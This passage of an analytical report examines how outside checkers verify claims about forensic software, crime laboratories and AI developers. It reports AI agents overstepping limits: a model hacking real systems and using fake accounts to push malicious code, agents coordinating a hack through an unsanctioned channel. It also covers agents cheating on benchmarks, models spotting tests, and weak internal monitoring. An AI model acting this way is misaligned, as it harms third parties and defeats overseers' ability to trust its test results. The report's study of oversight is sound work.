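These orders also keep the findings secret. An expert who discovers a fault in one case may be unable to tell the next defendant, who then has to pay for another expert and argue for access again. In *Ellis*, EFF and ACLU (2020) argued that any such order limits the public's right to see evidence used in a criminal trial, and so must be as narrow as possible. The FST finding became widely useful only after the judge lifted the order. Courts could protect the code while letting experts publish a description of any fault that affects results.

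An AI company could agree to a review on these terms without waiting for a lawsuit. Watermark detectors would be easier to open to review than TrueAllele, because the valuable secret is the key and the code can run with any key. A reviewer could create a test key, use it to mark some texts, and check every step of the detector. The company would then need to show that its public service runs the same code, but it would never have to share the real key. Google and Mistral have already published their watermarking methods, so they would seem to have little to lose.

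A model's weights are billions of numbers, and an expert can't find a fault by reading through them. Reviewers of broad claims about a model's behaviour therefore have to rely on tests and on the company's internal records, which makes the Horizon case more relevant to them than the disputes over TrueAllele's code.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides have mostly argued from a few known faults, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. A controlled comparison would be more informative. Researchers could plant 30 faults in copies of a genotyping program whose code is public. Ten might be small numerical errors like STRmix's, ten problems that appear only in rare conditions, like Chun's, and ten undocumented steps like FST's.

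Some teams would get only the running program and as many known samples as they wanted. Others would get only the code, and a third group would get both, with a debugger. All would have the same number of hours. The organisers would count the faults of each kind that each team found and the false alarms it raised, and measure how much the faults it missed could change a likelihood ratio.

If teams that had only the running program found nearly everything that could change a result, the Third Circuit's position would look much stronger. If they kept missing the undocumented steps, courts would have good reason to order access to the code whenever a defendant's liberty depends on the result. The same experiment would work on a watermark detector and probably cost less, because testers can produce as much marked and unmarked text as they need.

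## Does accreditation make a checker trustworthy?

Anyone who relies on a validation study has to trust the laboratory that did it. Crime laboratories usually cite their accreditation, which means an outside body has inspected them and found them competent to do particular tests.

Accreditation gets laboratories to write down their methods, train their staff and keep records, but it is poor at detecting false records. In April 2023 inspectors found the Colorado Bureau of Investigation's laboratory competent. Five months later an intern noticed an oddity in one analyst's DNA data, and the laboratory later found hundreds of affected cases. A further problem in AI is that the main standards for certifying companies deal with management and don't measure how often a detector is wrong.

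### From the standard to the laboratory

Accreditation works as a chain:

1. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories of every kind.
2. A laboratory applies for accreditation for named tests, which make up its scope.
3. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory against the standard. In the United States this is often the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and in Britain it is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).
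4. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, sets rules for the accreditation bodies. They inspect one another under an international arrangement, so that a laboratory in one country can rely on accredited work from another.

The scope of an accreditation can be very specific. In *Colorado Bureau of Investigation 2025*, an ANAB assessment, Hurley (2025) advised the laboratory that its listing for a type of cell covered hair roots but not similar cells in saliva. A customer should therefore ask to see the scope as well as the certificate.

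The checklist completed by Davis (2019), in *Colorado Bureau of Investigation 2019*, shows what inspectors look for. A laboratory must validate the methods it develops and revalidate them if a change affects the original validation. Analysts must pass a practical test before they work on evidence, and a qualified colleague must review a representative sample of reports. Managers must identify risks to impartiality, including those from the laboratory's ownership or finances.

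For many of these points, the evidence comes from documents and interviews. Davis marked the laboratory's work as impartial after reading a section of its quality manual and interviewing staff. Such evidence can show that a laboratory has a sensible policy, but staff under pressure might describe the policy accurately and still ignore it.

Inspectors also watch some analysts at work and read some case files, but they don't repeat most of the tests. Hughes (2023) notes in *Colorado Bureau of Investigation 2023* that the findings rest on a sample of the records, sites and staff available at the time.

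### The Colorado analyst

Yvonne Woods worked at the Colorado laboratory for nearly thirty years. Before building a DNA profile, an analyst measures how much DNA is in the sample and in a blank, which holds the same chemicals but no evidence. DNA in the blank suggests contamination, which the analyst has to investigate.

Woods deleted or altered some of these measurements, including readings from blanks and readings of male DNA, according to an internal report by the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2024). The laboratory found no evidence that Woods had invented DNA profiles, and thought Woods was trying to avoid extra work. Deleting a trace of male DNA in a rape case could still do serious harm, because it might end the search for the attacker's profile.

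People inside the laboratory raised concerns about Woods's work three times. The Colorado Sun reports that a coworker questioned Woods's testing in 2014. In 2018 the Bureau took Woods off criminal cases over suspected data manipulation, but reinstated Woods after a review and never told the agency's director the result. The intern's report in September 2023 finally led to a full investigation.

ANAB's inspections did not flag Woods's changes to data. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep the original version of any changed record, with the date of the change and the name of the person who made it. The Bureau later listed this among the rules Woods had broken. But in 2019, a year after the laboratory had caught Woods altering data, Davis marked it "Conforming" on this rule, citing a written policy, case records and amended reports. Davis did suggest recording more clearly when staff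 rejected data, which was close to the real problem. In 2023, Hughes reported only two faults, both in firearms work. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2023), issued that July, was valid until August 2027.

An inspector would have needed some luck to find the tampering. The laboratory identified 654 affected cases from 2008 to 2023, or about 41 a year. It received 2,342 DNA cases in 2025, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026). If earlier years were similar, an inspector who picked 20 DNA cases at random would have had about a 30% chance of including an affected one. To see the change, the inspector might then have had to compare the file with the instrument's raw data. The laboratory's own investigators could do this only for data from about August 2019 onward, because a former technical leader had told staff to delete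 older data.

The laboratory's internal audits had an obvious weakness because scientists chose the cases for review. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation has since decided that supervisors or its quality unit will choose them.

To find out whether anyone else had altered data, the laboratory recalculated ten randomly chosen cases for each of 40 current and former DNA scientists. It apparently found anomalies in the work of only one other analyst. However, the 654 affected cases were only about 6% of the 10,787 that Woods was known to have worked on. The chance that ten random cases would include none from an analyst who altered 6% of them is

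0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026) reports that the total has since passed 1,000. Even at that higher rate, a review of ten cases would miss the tampering more than a third of the time. The 400 recalculated cases are good evidence that tampering wasn't widespread, but they can't rule out tampering by any individual analyst.

### What accreditation did after the discovery

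Accreditation was more useful once the laboratory knew about the problem. ANAB required monthly updates, and the laboratory had a strong reason to investigate thoroughly. Forward Resolutions' *Forensic Services Audit and Assessment Report* (2025), which the state commissioned, says the extensive case review helped preserve the accreditation.

The review took staff away from new cases. In June 2025 the laboratory took an average of 450 days to complete DNA testing in sexual assault cases. The state set aside $3 million to retest Woods's old cases, but the Colorado Office of the State Auditor found that few people had asked for a retest and almost all of the money was unspent.

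If ANAB had used its main sanction, withdrawing accreditation, the laboratory would have had to stop testing and would have lost access to the national DNA database. Because the laboratory runs Colorado's part of that database, every local DNA laboratory in the state would have suffered too. ANAB has used this sanction before, against Washington DC's laboratory in 2021. But an accreditor is bound to hesitate before closing a laboratory on which a whole state depends, and it might also hesitate to withdraw accreditation from one of the few organisations able to audit a leading AI company.

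The later inspections are not very reassuring either. In 2025 Hurley found that internal audits were overdue at every DNA laboratory in the system. ANAB marked the fault as resolved without waiting for the audits, after the laboratory had analysed the cause and sent a schedule for July 2026.

Forward Resolutions warns that accreditation can't guarantee freedom from error or intentional misconduct. This is fair, and it means a certificate should do little to reassure someone who suspects a checker of dishonesty.

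### Randox

England had a similar failure in a private laboratory. In January 2017 Randox Testing Services, which tested blood and other samples for police, told them that staff at its Manchester laboratory might have manipulated data. The laboratory held ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation at the time. About 10,000 cases came into question, most of them involving drug-driving. Police had to arrange retests, but some samples had deteriorated too much to test again. Prosecutors dropped some cases and courts overturned dozens of convictions.

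The suspected tampering involved quality-control data, which show whether a batch of tests worked. The blanks Woods altered served the same purpose. Inspectors depend on such records to judge a laboratory, so falsifying them can mislead the inspector as well as the court. An AI auditor who reads only a developer's summary of its test results can be misled in the same way, and should ask for the original transcripts.

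### The English regulator

Until 2012 a state-owned laboratory service did much of the forensic work for police in England and Wales. The government closed it because it was losing money, and the work moved to private firms and the police's own units. A regulator set quality standards but had no legal power to enforce them.

The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the regulator that power. The regulator can now demand information and issue compliance notices, and its statutory code took effect in October 2023. The code requires accreditation for many activities. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) estimates how much casework complied, weighted by the number of cases.

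| Activity | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human DNA analysis | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Crime scene examination | 43% | 40% |
| Data from phones, computers and other devices | 19% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 2% |

Of the 33 activities in the 2025 survey, 19 had compliance of at least 75% and seven had less than 50%. These figures are rough because organisations reported on themselves and only 80 of the 136 on the survey system responded. The regulator also changed how it counted compliance, which may explain much of the apparent improvement in digital and video work. Audio compliance was probably low because providers used a permitted alternative to accreditation.

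Accreditation is well established in DNA analysis, where laboratories have had decades to settle their methods. It is much less established in digital forensics, where devices and software keep changing. AI detectors have more in common with digital forensics.

The regulator's powers have so far worked mainly as a threat. Gary Pugh, the Forensic Science Regulator until July 2025, used the power to demand information several times in the year covered by the regulator's report, but had not yet issued a compliance notice.

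Pugh also found that accreditation was not "aligned" with the purpose of regulation. Inspectors had visited all 149 sites that sent out crime scene investigators, even though each police department followed the same procedures at all its sites. The second version of the code, in force since October 2025, gives the Forensic Science Regulator more say over what inspectors assess. It also lifted the accreditation requirement for crime scene work until April 2027, because the existing accreditation no longer showed that a unit met the code. In June 2026 the regulator suspended that deadline too, according to *Regulator's Notification No. 01-2026* (2026).

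Under *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice*, forensic practitioners in England must state in every report whether all the work in it complied with the code. A defendant can't tell from the certificate on a laboratory's wall whether it covers the test in their case. The same kind of rule would suit AI detectors well. A watermark result could include a statement of whether an accredited laboratory had tested that version of the detector on texts of that length.

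Experts who review forensic evidence for the defence remain outside the code. Many work alone, and the Forensic Science Regulator fears that regulating them now could drive them out of business. Leaving them out seems right, since an unaccredited expert who can examine the original data may catch a mistake that an inspector missed. But a House of Lords committee concluded in February 2026 that forensic science in England and Wales was in serious decline, according to Solicitor News' *National scandal looms as forensic science system found in crisis* (2026).

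### Management standards for AI

An AI company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. The company has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, keep records and correct problems, and a certification firm inspects these arrangements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification firms, including the competence of their auditors.

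These standards can help a customer find out whether a company takes its responsibilities seriously, but they don't set a maximum error rate for a detector. In principle, a company could hold a certificate while its detector flagged one in 20 human-written texts as AI-generated, provided the company had identified the risk and had a process for dealing with it.

ISO/IEC 17025 is a better model for checking a detector. A laboratory could seek accreditation for a named test, such as measuring the false positive rate of a text watermark detector. It wouldn't have to wait for an official method, because the standard lets laboratories develop their own if they validate them. But without a common test, two laboratories using different methods could report very different error rates for the same detector, and the developer could hire the one that reported the lower rate.

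### What a detector test would need

Nemecek and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's transparency law require marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, but don't give a number. Their small test of SynthID-Text shows how much results can depend on the detection threshold. The detector missed all ten reworded texts at a threshold of 0.52, but with the same scores it would have detected four at 0.51. The test can't show which threshold is better, because it included no human-written texts that the lower one might have wrongly flagged.

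Nemecek and colleagues propose a shared library of tests and a scorecard with up to five points for each measure. These are some of the requirements for full marks:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| False positives | Under 0.1% on a curated set of human texts |
| Missed watermarks | Under 1% against a defined set of threats |
| Synonyms | Detection falls by less than 5% |
| Translation | The mark survives translation there and back in at least three languages |
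| Paraphrasing | The mark survives at least 90% of paraphrasing tools |
| Reproducibility | At least two independent laboratories confirm the results |

The first requirement is demanding but testable. A laboratory would need to check about 3,000 human-written texts with no false flags to support a false-flag rate below 0.1%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to Houston's blind tests. The paraphrasing requirement probably can't be met yet, since rephrasing removed most watermarks in the Meta and Maryland experiments.

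Accreditors should make a low false positive rate a condition for passing and report the other measures separately. If they added all the points together, a detector that often flagged human work as AI-generated could make up the lost points by supporting images and audio as well as text.

The library would also have to specify the alterations exactly. Nemecek and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each text while keeping as close as possible to its meaning, and a different model or a looser instruction could easily change the result. A standard should therefore specify the model, its version and the instruction, and all three should be updated as paraphrasing tools improve. Each result should also be reported with the length and subject of the texts.

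If every test text in the shared library is public, a developer can tune its detector so that it does better on those texts than on others. The library could publish some texts so that anyone can learn the method, and keep others private for official tests. Essays written before ChatGPT are fairly certain to be by humans, but laboratories would also need recent human essays, gathered under supervision, to match what universities now receive.

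The laboratory would only have to submit texts and read the answers, so the developer would not have to share its key. Nemecek and colleagues propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology certify detectors and keep a public register, while a faster-moving consortium maintains the library. Laboratories would test a detector before release, at regular intervals and after any serious failure. This division of work is sensible, but C2PA's reliance on companies' own reports is a reason not to let developers control the consortium. The EU could use such a library immediately, because its Code lets companies choose their own benchmarks only until recognised ones exist.

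### Who audits the AI auditors?

Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assessments, raises this question about the White House accord. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent reviews of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

Desai is right that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. Desai welcomes a new American service that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests make sense for products that change so fast. By contrast, Davis and Hughes reported that the full reassessments of Colorado's laboratory were four years apart.

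But accrediting the auditors would add another layer of inspection, and Colorado's laboratory already had all of those layers. Its inspectors needed to compare files with raw data and choose cases without the scientists' help. An accreditor of AI auditors should do both.

The accreditor should also test the auditors on questions to which it knows the answers. This is fairly easy for detectors. The accreditor could build one with a known fault, such as a high false positive rate on short texts, and send it to every laboratory that wants accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025 already lists comparisons between laboratories among the ways to validate a method.

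To test auditors of AI behaviour, an accreditor would need models with planted faults, and an auditor who found those might still miss a fault that arose by itself during training. Until researchers know how well success on planted faults carries over to real ones, accreditation can show that an auditor works carefully, but not that the auditor's conclusions are right.

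## What outside checkers of AI behaviour claims have been able to establish

People outside the AI companies have started checking claims about AI behaviour without waiting to be accredited. They have mostly agreed that the risk from current models is low, but they have been less convinced by the companies' evidence for it.

METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that the company might already have crossed one of its warning thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a Claude model take unauthorised actions that affected real people. These findings depended on unpublished reports, internal data, or a model without its usual safeguards. Testers who use only the AI products sold to the public have learned a lot about how often models cheat, but they can't check the broadest claims.

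### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The company had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm since February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's own report also disclosed the lapse described in that headline, so not every embarrassing disclosure came from outsiders.

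Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment claim for METR in October. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material missing from the public one, so they had to take much of the company's account of its tests and logs on trust. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced much deeper access for a METR team, but this review began under the old terms.

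Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

That reason will weaken as models improve. Roughly,

risk ≈ *c* × *m* × *f*

where *c* is the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, *m* is the chance that such a model would try, and *f* is the chance that the safeguards then fail. Take invented figures of 1%, 10% and 50%, which give a risk of 0.05%. If the next model raises *c* to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%, or fifty times higher. A company that relies on *c* being small needs to improve its alignment training and safeguards before it builds a much more capable model.

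Anthropic uses all three parts in its argument but is not very confident about the last. According to its report, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a hidden misalignment that pervades its behaviour.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because a method that nearly always gives a reassuring answer tells people very little. Suppose it would report low risk 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who started at even odds should then be only

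0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

confident after hearing the good news. METR gave no such percentages, but its doubt is of this kind.

Seeing Anthropic's internal report helped METR most clearly in assessing the company's monitoring of its own models. Anthropic reviews transcripts of what its models do inside the company and blocks some actions outright. Examples that it withheld from the public version led METR to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

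Companies may have good reason to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help people or models evade it. But failures are usually the sensitive part of a safeguard's record, so a company that publishes everything else will make its safeguards look better than they are, even if nobody means to mislead.

Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. It sent METR comments before publication, and METR made minor changes to the wording and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic's report had also acknowledged some of the same points in its list of limitations, which says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

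METR's agreement is some evidence, but it is the best guess of three people who read one document written by the company they were checking.

### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR had far better access for its next assessment, but Anthropic let it publish less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. A large speed-up could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than safety staff expect.

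In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

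Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could easily have assumed 1.5, and only someone with the private figures could have corrected that assumption.

In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

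Readers can't examine most of the reasons for these conclusions. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, because a rival that learned how to speed up its research could make the whole field more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive Anthropic has. The redactions matter more because METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and experts' conclusions are a poor substitute for data they could reasonably disagree about.

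Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for publishing as much evidence as possible in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust evaluators' scientific judgement. Published evidence also lets rival companies copy safety methods that work, and helps everyone else spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company.

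Cotra's more basic complaint is that most company safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. The factor-of-two claim is an exception. It contained a number, so METR could catch the gap between the public and private versions. A company that says only that a risk is "low" gives an outside checker much less to test.

The August investigation of OpenAI came closer to Cotra's ideal. OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff, including Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the text notes every redaction by OpenAI that was important to the conclusions. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as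 the report's authors can.

Companies will probably find it easier to be open about past incidents than about current research. Explaining what went wrong last month may embarrass a company, but it helps competitors less than explaining how the company trains its next model.

Outsiders can also compare companies, which no developer can do from its own records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. If four companies accept those terms, a fifth will find it harder to call them impossible.

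### What AISI saw when it ran the model

Outside checkers can find weak arguments by reading documents, but running a model can also reveal behaviour that nobody has written about. In August 2026 AISI reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

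In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate for ordinary customers would be different, because few of them ask a model without safeguards to break into a network.

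Anthropic studied the transcripts and published its findings in October, alongside an independent report by AISI. According to XenoSpectrum, both reports found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training, or from newer models more often detecting that they are being tested, in which case good test results would offer little reassurance.

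Testers could help settle this by running newer models on pairs of tasks that are identical except that one version contains obvious signs of a test, such as a made-up company name. If a model behaved better only when those signs were present, awareness of the test would be the likelier explanation. But the other version would have to be convincing, and the more realistic a test is, the more care testers need to take that the model can't harm anyone.

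Outside testers have not always kept their tests isolated from the internet. Anthropic says the four break-ins by Claude models that it had already disclosed all happened in tests built by a single evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

The configuration mistake explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it behaved as it did once there. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic later backed away from this claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A developer naturally prefers the explanation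 that blames the test, so people outside the company should read the transcripts too.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Anyone can buy access to a public model and test it. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
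|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Testers can often find cheating by reading the record of what an agent did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives examples from 2025 models. In a set of 40 hacking challenges, its testers caught OpenAI models solving tasks with answers found online, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. In a programming test built from real software bugs, an agent could cheat by looking up a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

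The tracker allows comparisons that no company's own report could. Google's two models are far apart, at 8.0% and 62.8%, so a customer who relies on the developer's name could choose badly. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is also far too large to be explained by small differences in how Gray Swan set up the runs.

The smaller gaps are harder to interpret. If each scenario counts equally, an agent that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer could avoid the first agent's weakness by not giving it that kind of task, but would have to watch the second agent all the time. Results for each scenario would therefore be more useful than the average.

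Even the best score leaves plenty of cheating at scale. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Tests like these can check claims about how a public model behaves in situations that a tester can set up. If a developer said its agent almost never cheats, or cheats less than the previous version, Gray Swan could refute that claim within days. Other companies could rerun the scenarios if Gray Swan shared them, though developers could then train their models to pass.

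Outside testers are much less useful for checking the claims in Anthropic's risk report. A model that hides an ability from the company will hide it from Gray Swan too. Outsiders can't buy access to a model that a company uses only internally, or see whether the company's monitoring would have caught an agent that cheated. They also can't check claims about very rare behaviour, because supporting a claim that something happens less than once in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 runs in which it never happened.

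Outside tests can also be too easy, as METR found with Mythos 5 in June. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer to be more confident.

### The rules on outside checking

The White House accord of September 2026 committed its signatories to hiring outside auditors, but set no dates. In December the six signatories agreed to these deadlines, as Stan reports:

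- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Each company picks its own auditor and, unless someone sets up a common fund, pays for the audit, as factories in Gujarat used to. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, though a company that misses one faces bad publicity and perhaps disapproval from the White House.

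Three other sets of rules have legal force behind them, though only the European one requires an outside evaluation.

| Rules | What they require | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor | None |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of any role for outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
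| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosure, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses a systemic risk, or could do harm on a very large scale. A company can skip this independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search.

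There are so few qualified evaluators that the second exception could easily leave the rule with little effect. A company that used the exception would have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment, but could still release the model.

The code's terms for testing after release are better. Signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. AISI was able to make its findings partly because Mythos 5's safeguards were off. Each company still decides which evaluators qualify, using criteria it writes itself. As with the code on marking AI content, companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

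California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and to disclose, when they release a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. The law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful to outside checkers. If an evaluator with inside access found that a public claim contradicted the company's records, the state's attorney general could sue.

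### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined federal legislation that would go much further, though he opposes a general pause. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

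Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in September, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report. The November plan partly addresses this objection, because evaluators would have legal backing and the government could act on what they found. It would work best if companies couldn't choose or dismiss the evaluators.

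David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules its challengers can't afford. But the audits are cheap for a company that trains frontier models, and rules limited to such companies would spare most start-ups. A mandatory wait would also hurt the leader most, because it has the strongest model to hold back.

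The charge of capture is more plausible for the details. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If Congress required embedded evaluators now, it might well copy the arrangements Anthropic has already built. Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden much state law, and Calvin thought it set a very high bar for blocking a model. Lawmakers can guard against capture by having someone other than the developers write the terms of access.

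### What would show that outside review changes decisions

Outside review has led Anthropic to revise its risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version sent in March, and expected the public text to change to match. Something similar happened in May with the February report on automated research (METR, 2026). In its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

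There is less evidence that outside checkers have changed companies' decisions. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but they did so after a wave of incidents, which might have led them to slow down even without any reviewers.

METR's view that Anthropic's July models may have crossed the early warning threshold is a good test of whether outside review matters. If it does, Anthropic should either act as though the models had crossed the threshold or publish its reasons for disagreeing. Its response would be easier to judge if it had said in advance what it would do. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic's current safety policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, but that flexibility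 also makes it easy for the company to accept a reviewer's finding and carry on as before.

A simple procedure would produce better evidence of whether auditors' reviews alter companies' decisions. Before managers read an auditor's report, they would write down the planned release date, the safeguards and the limits on internal use, and give the auditor a sealed copy. After the release, the auditor would publish whether any of these had changed and what reason the company gave. If nothing changed in 20 reviews, the share of reviews that alter a decision would probably be below about 15%.

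That count would leave out problems that staff find because they know a reviewer is coming, as happened with Anthropic's fourth break-in. Companies could record those cases too, with the date each review was announced.

The board meetings due by the end of January will be too early for a full audit to have had much influence, but they will show whether auditors report directly to the board committee or through the managers whose work they are checking.

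## What third-party custody of AI detectors would look like, and how it could fail

An editor who wants to know whether Claude wrote an article has to ask Anthropic. A third-party custodian, a body that is neither the developer nor the person relying on the result, could change that by holding the watermark key and running the test itself. Or it might only measure how often the company's detector is wrong.

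Measuring a detector's errors is the easiest place for a third party to start, because the company can keep the watermark key to itself. A custodian with a copy of the key could give an accused student an answer independent of the company, but the key could then be stolen from either of them. Outsiders can also look for a watermark without a key, though this works poorly on the kind that Claude and Gemini use.

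### Blind samples

The developer keeps the key and still runs the detector. An outside body tests the detector by mixing texts of known origin into the real requests from newspapers and universities, as Houston's crime laboratory mixes made-up cases into its real casework. The outside body learns only how the detector scored the test texts.

Suppose it submits 1,000 unmarked texts and the detector flags 10. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but another 1,000 texts might have produced six flags or 15. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

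[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of texts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the range is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. That is consistent with a claimed rate of 1% but not with a claim of 0.1%, since a detector that good would flag ten or more of 1,000 texts less than once in a million tries.

Confirming a rate of 0.1% takes many more texts. Flagging none of 3,000 texts would support a rate below 0.1%, but even a detector with a true rate of 0.05% would do that only about 22% of the time. A fairer test would use about 15,000 texts. If the detector flagged 15 of them, the interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.16%.

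Checking even lower false-positive rates takes enormous samples, and it isn't safe to rely on theoretical rates instead. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on a million unmarked texts each. In theory, the SelfHash detector should have flagged about 10, but it flagged 136. A test on 1,000 texts would probably have missed the problem, while a test on 100,000 would have produced about 14 flags instead of the expected one.

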